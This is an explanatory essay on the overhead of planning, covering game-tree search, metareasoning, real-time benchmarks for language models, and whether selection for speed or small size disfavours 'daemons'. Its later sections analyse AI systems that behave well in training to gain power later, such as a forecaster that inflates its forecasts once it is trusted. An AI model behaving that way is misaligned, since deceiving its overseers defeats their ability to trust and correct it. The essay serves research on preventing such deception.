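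It may be larger, because pruning uses earlier results to decide what to skip. In the nine-ending tree used earlier to explain alpha-beta pruning, a single processor examined 5 endings, one after another. Nine processors would finish in one round but examine all 9. They couldn't skip the remaining replies to move B because the search wouldn't yet have established that move A guaranteed a score of 15.

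A fixed number of processors helps only a little. With four choices per move and no pruning, a thousand times as many processors let the planner look about five moves further ahead in the same time. If pruning were perfect and coordinating the processors added no overhead, they would let it look about ten moves further.

Physical space also limits how many processors can search in parallel. A 100-move game with two choices per move has 2^100 lines of play, and one processor per line, at one cubic millimetre each, would take up more space than the Earth. Signals can't travel faster than light, so within a time t a processor can communicate only with others inside a sphere whose volume grows like t³. If processors have a minimum size, only polynomially many can contribute to an answer within polynomial time. One ordinary processor could simulate them all in polynomial time, so if P differs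 from PSPACE, such parallel hardware can't keep the worst-case delay polynomial.

### When to stop searching

Few planners search everything, so the actual overhead depends on when they stop. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each piece of computation as an action with a benefit and a cost. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarizes their formula for the value of a computation S:

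value(S) = expected improvement in the decision − cost of the time S takes.

The planner keeps performing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then makes the move that currently looks best.

Suppose move A has an estimated value of 0.60 and move B 0.50. Searching B for another second has a 20% chance of raising its estimate to 0.80 and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.425. If the estimate rises, the planner switches to B and gains 0.20. If it falls, the planner plays A, as it would have without the search. The expected gain is 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04, so the search is worthwhile if a one-second delay loses less than 0.04 in value. If the search could raise B's estimate only to 0.59, it would gain nothing, because the planner would choose A either way.

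Alpha-beta pruning skips positions that can't affect the choice of move. Russell and Wefald's rule also skips those that probably won't affect it enough to justify the time spent examining them. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013; first presented in 1990) tested a program based on the rule against alpha-beta search at Othello, with the same evaluation function for both. Against a two-move search, each program won 8 games, and Russell's examined 9,280 positions while alpha-beta examined 44,866. Against a six-move search, Russell's program won 6 games to 2 and examined 76,371 positions, while alpha-beta examined 4,640,323.

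The second result, a roughly sixtyfold reduction in positions, comes from only eight games. Counting positions also leaves out the time the program took to estimate which computations were worthwhile. Russell acknowledged that the exact formulas were hard to evaluate during play, and his program used approximations and precomputed tables.

These programs judged each computation as if the planner had to move immediately afterwards. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, had already shown that this assumption does not hold in general, although their Othello program beat alpha-beta with it. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, explain that the assumption makes a planner stop too early, because it often takes more than one computation to change the planner's choice of move.

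For example, suppose A is known to be worth 0.60, and simulations of B have produced one win and one loss. If every win rate was equally likely at first, B's estimated value after s wins in n simulations is (s + 1)/(n + 2), so it is now 0.50. One more win would raise it to 0.60, which only equals A's value, so under the one-step rule the next simulation has no value and the planner stops.

Two more wins would raise the estimate to 0.67. The probability of two wins is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the expected gain is 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.02. A planner that runs the second simulation only if the first is a win runs 1.5 simulations on average. Looking two simulations ahead is therefore worthwhile if the penalty per simulation is less than about 0.013.

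Hay and colleagues also proved a limit on how long an ideal planner deliberates when each computation lowers its score by a fixed penalty. Its average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by that penalty. The value of perfect information is how much better the planner would do, on average, if it learned the true value of every move without any computation. If that value is 0.15 and the penalty is 0.001, the average is at most 150. An individual decision can take longer. In one of their examples, a move wins either a third or two thirds of its simulations, and the alternative wins half. If the penalty is small enough, the planner should continue whenever the move's simulated wins and losses differ by no more than one. Wins and losses could alternate for any length of time, though the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of simulations.

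UCT has no such stopping rule. It comes from the study of gambling machines, where every trial has real consequences, whereas simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. Hay and colleagues therefore argue that UCT runs too few simulations of moves that currently look bad.

### Opponents that act while the planner thinks

In chess the position doesn't change while a player thinks, and the clock determines how much a delay hurts. In many other conflicts the opponent keeps acting, so the harm from a delay depends on what the opponent can do during it.

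Suppose an intruder is copying a company's files, and the security team can either respond now or analyse the attack further. The first minute of analysis would lead to a response that saves an extra 4% of the files, the second minute a further 2%, and the third a further 0.5%. If the intruder copies 1% of the files per minute, the team should analyse for two minutes and then respond. At 3% per minute, it should stop analysing after one minute. At 5% per minute, it should respond immediately, even though analysis would improve the response.

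The harm from slow planning can also increase suddenly at a deadline. Shperberg, Coles and colleagues study how to divide planning effort among several partial plans that expire at different times. A plan to take a bus, for example, is useful only if the agent finishes planning in time to catch it. Suppose the bus plan needs four more minutes of work and expires in five, while a taxi plan needs three minutes and doesn't expire. The agent can complete both if it finishes the bus plan first, but if it finishes the taxi plan first, it has only two minutes left for the bus plan.

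An opponent that doesn't wait for its turn can also make the search longer. A full search of the example game takes nearly five minutes at a millisecond per call. If the opponent made an extra move every minute, it would make four before the planner finished, and considering every possibility for them would multiply the number of futures by 4^4 = 256. The search would then take about 20 hours, during which the opponent would make more than a thousand moves. The planner therefore has to use a search short enough to finish before the position changes much.

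### Language models with extended reasoning

Language models can answer directly or first write out intermediate reasoning, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At 50 tokens per second, a 10-token answer takes a fifth of a second. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about 40 seconds.

A model may use the extra tokens to compare moves and anticipate replies, which need not involve tree search, but it may also use them to recall a fact or check arithmetic. The number of extra tokens therefore measures the overhead of reasoning in general, and planning may account for only part of it.

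In many tasks, the delay does not directly harm the result. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) describes coding and most computer use as tasks in which the environment stays still until the model acts. A real-time environment keeps changing while the model reasons. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives the example of a video game in which Mario keeps moving towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. A test that pauses the game during each response does not measure the effect of the delay, so its scores may not predict how well the model plays when the game keeps running.

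*Gym-Anything-RT* (2026) measured the effect of delay by comparing the same tasks with and without pauses. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna passed 6.0% of the real-time tasks at normal speed and 29.8% when the environment paused until the model acted. If it passed all the same tasks with pauses that it passed at normal speed, then delay made it fail about 80% of the tasks it was able to do.

The researchers conclude that frontier models fail in real time mainly because they respond slowly. Slowness doesn't seem to explain all of Luna's failures, because it still failed 70% of the tasks when it had as much time as it needed.

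At normal speed, the pass rate was 8% at the lowest level of reasoning effort tested and 9% at the highest, so the extra reasoning brought almost no benefit. It helped more as the environment slowed down, which suggests that the reasoning was useful but usually came too late. Even when the environment ran at 1/64 of its normal speed, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting scored 18 points lower than it did with pauses.

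The best amount of reasoning can change within a single task. *Realtime-Bench* (2026) points out that in Tetris, a model has time to compare several placements while a piece is high above the stack. When the piece is lower, the model has to decide sooner because it also needs time to move the piece into position. A better placement can then produce a worse result if the model chooses it too late to carry it out. *Realtime-Bench* recommends training models to weigh the benefit of further computation against the risk of acting too late, which is the same trade-off as in Russell and Wefald's rule.

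Some systems combine quick responses with slower, deeper reasoning. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) compared reactive agents, which limit their reasoning to respond quickly, with planning agents, which reason at length. AgileThinker, a system that combines the two approaches, consistently did better than either as the tasks became harder and the time pressure increased. In *The World Won't Wait*, a model instead reasons slowly between attempts at a game and uses the results to act quickly during the next attempt.

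## Whether selecting for speed disfavours planners

Some AI safety researchers like the idea that a search for fast systems might pass over planners, because of a problem that Paul Christiano describes in *Open question* (2018). Suppose we look for a program that has made good predictions in the past and then rely on it. We may find a planner with a goal of its own, which predicts well only because the search would otherwise reject it. If accurate predictions no longer serve its goal, it may stop making them. Christiano calls such a planner a daemon.

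For example, a program that forecasts how many computers a company will need might have the goal of making the company buy more. Its forecasts would be accurate while the company was comparing it with rival programs, and too high once the company used them to set its budget.

Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction AIXI uses, favours short programs however long they take to run. Christiano is fairly sure that daemons are a problem for it. A short program might simulate a world in which intelligent beings evolve, and those beings might choose the program's output to influence whoever relies on it. Cohen and Hutter reply that such beings would have to pick our world from all the worlds they might want to influence. They argue that a program could pick from the same worlds directly, without simulating the beings, and would therefore be shorter.

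### The smallest circuit

Christiano suspects that daemons would not arise if we selected only for speed. To make this precise, he asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. Each gate in a circuit operates once, so the number of gates measures the total work.

He argues that a daemon has to answer the question "Should I predict well?" before it predicts. We could replace the gates it uses for this with the fixed answer "yes". The new circuit would make the same predictions with fewer gates, and it could never decide to predict badly. The smallest circuit therefore shouldn't contain this kind of reasoning.

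This argument applies only to reasoning that the task doesn't need. Suppose a circuit predicts a chess player's moves using a million gates, of which 990,000 compare possible moves and 10,000 work out whether accurate predictions serve the circuit's goal. Replacing those 10,000 gates with a fixed "yes" makes the circuit 1% smaller. The other 990,000 remain, unless the moves can be predicted with fewer gates. So the smallest circuit may plan even if Christiano's conjecture is true.

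A reader of the post proposed a case in which the smallest accurate circuit may have to contain an agent that wants us to lose. We play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict its moves. If the opponent plans, the circuit may have to carry out the same planning. This could be seen as just the model of an opponent that we asked for, so the reader added that the later games differ from the training games, and that the opponent knows this and chooses its early moves so that our predictions will fail later. A circuit that copies the opponent accurately also copies this strategy. Here the harmful planning is part of what the circuit has to predict, so it can't be replaced with "yes".

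Christiano points out two obstacles to a proof. The first is that nobody has defined a daemon precisely enough to prove a theorem about one. The second is that the natural proof would give a procedure for turning any daemon into a smaller circuit, but a circuit's parts can be so entangled that no efficient procedure could separate them. The smaller circuit might still exist, and the conjecture doesn't require that anyone be able to find it. He also doubts that the question matters much in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity.

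### The speed prior

A prior is a weighting of hypotheses, in this case programs, before any data arrive. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, proposed one that takes running time into account as well as length. The simplest version gives each program the weight

2^(−length)/time,

where length is in bits and time is in steps. Its cost in bits is therefore length + log₂(time), and the program with the lowest cost has the most weight. One extra bit of length halves a program's weight, and so does doubling its running time.

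A 100-bit program that takes 1,024 steps scores 100 + 10 = 110 bits. A 105-bit program that takes 16 steps scores 105 + 4 = 109 bits, so it has twice the weight.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) introduced this version in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* and showed that Schmidhuber's original prior counts program length twice. Schmidhuber defined his prior by running all programs in phases. In phase i, a program of length ℓ gets 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so one that needs t steps first finishes in about phase ℓ + log₂ t. The prior gives the phase a weight of 2^(−i) and the program another factor of 2^(−ℓ), so the program's total weight is roughly 2^(−2ℓ)/t. This formula gives the two programs above weights of about 2^(−210) and 2^(−214), with the slower one weighted 16 times as heavily.

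Either way, a program that becomes slower relative to its competitors as the data accumulate eventually loses its influence. Suppose a planner and a pure predictor both reproduce a sequence of n symbols. The predictor takes n steps and the planner takes n², but the planner is 20 bits shorter. In the simple version, the planner has more weight until n reaches about a million, when the penalty for its extra running time cancels its 20-bit advantage in length. After that, the predictor has more weight.

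The penalty for a constant-factor overhead does not grow with the length of the sequence. A planner that always takes twice as long as the predictor loses one bit, and one that takes 1% longer loses about a seventieth of a bit. The speed prior therefore penalises exponential search heavily but hardly penalises a small amount of extra reasoning, which is the kind that Christiano's argument is about.

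Filan and colleagues prove that neither version of the speed prior can be computed in polynomial time. The speed prior is a theoretical model of selection for speed, and nobody trains large systems by calculating it.

### Storing an answer instead of searching for it

Abram Demski used the simple version to argue against daemons in *Exorcizing the Speed Prior?* (2018). He assumed that a system can be intelligent only by trying every possibility or by using built-in knowledge to narrow the search, and that each bit of knowledge at best halves the search time.

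Under this assumption, a daemon that solves a problem by search has no more weight than a program that contains the solution. If there are 2^30 possible answers, trying them all adds about 30 bits for running time, and writing down the right one adds 30 bits for length. A search with 10 bits of built-in knowledge tries only 2^20 answers, so its total is also 10 + 20 = 30 bits.

Demski calls the argument "very fake" and gives reasons to doubt its assumption. For example, a complex enough environment might make general reasoning easier to learn than a big collection of stored responses. He concludes that the dangerous case may be intelligence that doesn't work by search, since it could solve problems with less computation than either of his two methods.

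A commenter gave the counterexample of solving 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, where each unknown is 0 or 1 and only whether a sum is odd or even matters. Trying every combination takes up to 2^1000 steps. Gaussian elimination uses each equation in turn to remove one unknown from all the other equations, which takes about 1,000³ = 10^9 steps. Its penalty is about 30 bits (log₂ 10^9) plus the length of a short program, while storing the solution can take 1,000 bits. The program's length stays the same as the number of unknowns increases, so its advantage keeps growing.

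The commenter thought Demski's assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, where no such shortcut is known. But the commenter doubted that intelligence resembles these problems, and said that if it did, every intelligent system would need an enormous description.

### The cost of search in the example game

The ten-move example game shows how an opponent affects this argument. Demski doesn't calculate such a case, but his formula for the computation required is easy to apply to it.

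If one agent chooses all ten moves, with four choices each time, there are 4^10 = 2^20 plans, so a program that tries them all is penalised 20 bits for running time. A stored plan takes two bits per move, which is also 20 bits, so the two tie, as Demski's argument implies.

If the opponent makes every second move, a full search still examines 2^20 endings, which counts as 20 bits. But the stored answer has to be a strategy, which takes 682 bits, or two bits for each of 341 decision points.

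| Game | Cost of searching, in bits | Cost of storing the answer, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 moves, no opponent | 20 | 20 |
| 10 moves, opponent makes half of them | 20 | 682 |
| 40 moves, no opponent | 80 | 80 |
| 40 moves, opponent makes half of them | 80 | about 733 billion |

Demski's tie would return if the program searched by testing complete strategies one at a time, because there are 2^682 of them. But minimax, like Gaussian elimination, is a short method that finds an answer much faster than such trial and error. So the speed prior can favour the planner when there is an opponent.

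The table leaves out the length of the programs. A searching program must contain the rules of the game and the search procedure, while a program with a stored strategy needs only a way to look up moves. If the rules and search procedure take 662 bits more than the lookup code, the ten-move comparison favours the stored strategy instead. In the forty-move game, no realistic program is long enough to change the result.

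The prior can also favour a stored strategy over search if the strategy is short. The full strategy has a smaller penalty than the search only if it has fewer than ten entries, which could happen if the opponent always made nearly the same replies. A strategy that follows a pattern can be much shorter than its table. "Copy the opponent's last move", for example, might take a few dozen bits instead of 682. Schmidhuber's version of the prior favours storage less because it counts length twice. Under that version, even the plain ten-move plan has a penalty of 40 bits, compared with 20 for the search.

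The speed prior can favour a slower program, even though it is supposed to favour speed. Suppose the program has to play a million games. The searching program examines about 2^40 endings in total, so its penalty rises to 40 bits. The stored strategy has a penalty of about 700 bits, mostly for its length, so the speed prior still favours the search, although the stored strategy would use less electricity.

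### Counting gates

Counting gates reverses the result. A circuit has no loops, so it can't reuse the same few gates to examine each ending in turn. Just combining the results of 2^20 endings with "and" and "or" takes about a million gates. A circuit that looks up the stored strategy needs about 2,000, because the whole strategy requires 672 selections between two stored bits, and each selection takes about three gates.

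That comparison is for a single game. If the circuit receives the rules as part of its input and must play any of many games, the look-up circuit needs about 2,000 gates per game, while the searching circuit can use the same gates for all of them. If applying the rules to one ending takes 20 gates, the searching circuit has roughly 22 million gates. It becomes the smaller of the two at around 11,000 games, provided the strategies for those games have no common pattern.

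So whether selection for speed works against planners depends on how we measure speed, and on how many different problems the system must solve.

### A smallest circuit that learns

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger uses the same effect to argue that Christiano's conjecture may be false. He considers tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". A circuit that handles only one set of training data can store the finished classifier, but he expects the smallest circuit that handles enough different sets to contain a learning algorithm, which searches for a model that fits the data it is given.

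Even if the learning algorithm is the fastest way to find a model, it need not find the fastest model. If the algorithm prefers simple models, and the simplest successful model for at least one task is a daemon, the circuit will produce and run that daemon when it receives the task. Hubinger then combines all the tasks into one, in which the circuit receives one of the original tasks at random. The smallest circuit that does well enough on average contains the same learning algorithm, so it behaves like a daemon on some inputs.

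Christiano's replacement doesn't help here. The circuit never computes whether it should predict well, and the daemon doesn't exist until the circuit has received the data and searched for a model.

One reader of Hubinger's post asked why the smallest circuit would learn a policy when it could contain the policy from the start. People use machine learning because they can't write a good image classifier directly, but a search over all circuits would find the direct solution if it were smaller. Hubinger answered with the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. If there are enough functions, stepping downhill should beat looking up each answer in a table. The reader agreed that a table would fail if there were infinitely many inputs, but still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to beat general learning.

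Another reader noticed that the formal proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches or learns. It shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks misbehaves on one of them, then the smallest circuit for some single task also misbehaves. The converse is trivial because a single task is also a set of tasks, so the two statements are equivalent. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general than he had presented it. He had described the learning algorithm to explain why such a set of tasks might plausibly exist.

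The proof therefore doesn't refute Christiano's conjecture. The case against the conjecture assumes that learning is the most efficient way to handle some natural collection of tasks, and that this learning sometimes produces a daemon. The first assumption is plausible, since even in the small calculation above, general methods do better once there are enough problems. The second is the original worry about searching for programs, applied to a search that the circuit itself runs. Removing that worry would require the smallest circuit to search only for other small circuits, and Hubinger left open how to ensure this.

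### Deriving a goal or storing it

Other arguments for speed pressure compare planners with one another. An anonymous post, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), describes a hypothetical planner that stores a description of roughly what its training rewards and pursues that. A daemon can have a simpler goal and so a shorter description, which selection for simplicity favours. But on every task the daemon must work out that doing well serves its goal, and what doing well involves, so selection for speed favours the first planner.

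Which effect is stronger depends on the exchange rate between length and time. The anonymous author expects that, at most reasonable rates, storing a fact takes less length and time combined than deriving it, because finding a fact by search means considering several wrong candidates first. The author calls this intuition vague and suggests measuring the rate in existing systems.

The speed prior's own penalty on running time seems too small to disfavour a daemon that derives the right goal instead of storing it. Suppose a task takes a million steps, storing the goal takes 20 bits, and deriving it takes 1,000 steps. The derivation makes the program 0.1% slower, which adds a penalty of 0.0014 bits, so the daemon keeps an advantage of almost 20 bits. Storing the goal would be favoured only if the penalty grew in proportion to the extra time, at more than one bit for every 50 steps.

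Joe Carlsmith makes a similar comparison in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later. He supposes that a network performs up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input and that a daemon uses at least ten of them, or about 0.1% of its computation, to decide to do well in training. He also supposes that representing the intended goal takes at most a million of the network's trillion parameters, or 0.0001%. On these assumptions, the share of computation the daemon uses for the extra reasoning is a thousand times the share of parameters its simpler goal saves.

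Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity. But he treats a given percentage of the computation as about as important as the same percentage of the parameters. Under the simple speed prior, 0.1% more computation is penalised by only 0.0014 bits, while a million parameters would take a million bits to store even at one bit each. His conclusion could be right for actual training, which doesn't follow the speed prior, but the percentages alone don't establish it.

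He is cautious about the estimate. A network might do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion rather than repeat the reasoning. Both differences are also so small that other influences, such as when the developers decide to stop training, could outweigh them. The argument works only if training is sensitive to a saving of a tenth of a percent.

Carlsmith also considers a possible disadvantage of planning that doesn't depend on counting steps. A system that treats the task as a means to something else might perform worse than one whose capacity all goes into the task. Similarly, someone who stacks bricks only for a distant payment may be worse at it than someone who enjoys the work and has developed a feel for it. Carlsmith regards this argument as speculative and gives it little weight.

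### Average and maximum computation

A limit on computation can fail to restrict extra reasoning on easier inputs if it applies only to the hardest ones. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* (2022), Paul Colognese distinguishes pressure favouring the program with the lowest maximum computation on any input from pressure favouring the program with the lowest average.

Suppose half of the inputs take 1,000 steps to solve and half take 100. A program that only solves them takes at most 1,000 steps and 550 on average. A daemon could spend an extra 200 steps on each easy input, taking 300 in total, without raising the maximum. The average would rise to 650, an increase of 18%, so only selection for average speed would count against the daemon.

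Colognese defines misbehaviour as computation that doesn't improve performance, so misbehaviour raises the average running time by definition. But the fastest successful program might still misbehave, because the search might not include an otherwise identical program without the extra reasoning. Colognese accepts that Hubinger's kind of case could occur, though he thinks it unlikely. Memory also weakens the pressure against misbehaviour. If a daemon can store a conclusion and use it on thousands of later tasks, the time spent reaching it becomes negligible per task.

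Strong pressure to reduce average computation can also produce something close to a look-up table for the training tasks, which would be fast but useless on new tasks. Colognese suggests also testing candidates on other kinds of tasks and rejecting those that don't generalize. A commenter objected that the easiest way to pass such a test may be to add a few more entries to the table.

### A part that only approves

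Cohen and Hutter apply a version of Christiano's argument to neural networks that learn to imitate people. A daemon in such a network needs one part that computes what a person would do and another that determines whether to output it. During training, the second part's answer is always yes, because any other answer would make the imitation worse. A constant could therefore replace that part.

They expect training to make this replacement, or to put the parameters to better use. For instance, the same part of the network could improve the imitation by learning to recognize when the first prediction was wrong. Training would then favour removing the daemon even if nobody selects for speed or simplicity. Standard training changes each parameter in whichever direction improves the predictions, and Cohen and Hutter argue that a part with such a simple choice to make couldn't prevent these changes.

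The argument is clearest when the deciding and predicting parts are separate. If they share most of their computation, removing one could damage the other, much as in Christiano's example of entangled circuits. The argument also gives no reason to expect training to remove planning that improves the output.

### Networks with a fixed running time

A more basic objection is that these arguments concern programs or circuits of different sizes, while training usually adjusts the weights of a single fixed-size network. One pass through a standard network takes the same number of operations whether it uses them to solve the task, to pursue another goal or to do nothing useful, so such training doesn't reward speed. Extra reasoning can still lower accuracy, because it occupies layers and weights that could have improved the output.

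Developers can exert some pressure towards speed by choosing the size of the network. Colognese describes training a small network first and moving to a slightly larger one only if the small one fails, but he thinks that training repeatedly would take far too much compute. Choosing the network's size also limits only the maximum computation it can do.

Choosing the smallest network that fits the training data would also hurt performance on new data. In a passage quoted in *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, Hubinger refers to experiments on "double descent", in which performance on new data first improves as networks grow, then gets worse, then improves again. It is worst at about the size where networks can only just fit the training data, which is the size this method would select. The anonymous author replies that a moderate preference for speed needn't shrink networks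 that far, and that passes that use less compute let developers train on more examples with the same budget.

Some designs let the running time vary. One of Colognese's proposals attaches output layers to the middle of a network and rewards it for answering early, so that it stops sooner on easy inputs. Another lets a network run several times on the same task, using its earlier output as a scratchpad, and penalizes the average number of runs.

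The second design resembles language models that reason before they answer. Each token takes another pass through the network, so the running time is no longer fixed, and training can penalize it directly. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used a length penalty to train its model Kimi k1.5. The model wrote several answers to each question. Among the correct ones, the shortest gained 0.5 points, the longest lost 0.5, and the rest fell in between by length. Long wrong answers also lost points, but short wrong answers gained nothing.

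Suppose three correct answers have 500, 1,000 and 2,500 tokens, giving them length adjustments of +0.5, +0.25 and −0.5. If a correct answer is worth 1 point and the length penalty counts in full, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 0.5 points, while a wrong answer earns at most 0. Adding 50 unnecessary tokens to the second answer would lower its reward by 0.025 points. Unlike the speed prior's penalty, this one grows in proportion to the extra length, so even modest amounts of extra reasoning reduce the reward.

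Even with the penalty, training removes look-ahead only when the model can find the right move without it. If the model needs 2,500 tokens of look-ahead to find the right move, it earns 0.5 points by looking ahead and at most 0 otherwise. The training that *Realtime-Bench* recommends would likewise teach a model to plan less when time is short, but to keep planning when the delay is worth it.

A length penalty also counts only tokens, and look-ahead within a single forward pass, like that found in Leela's chess network, adds none. A model trained with such a penalty may therefore learn to make some comparisons within a pass instead of writing them out, or to recognize good moves without comparing them at all. The second change would make it more like a stored policy.
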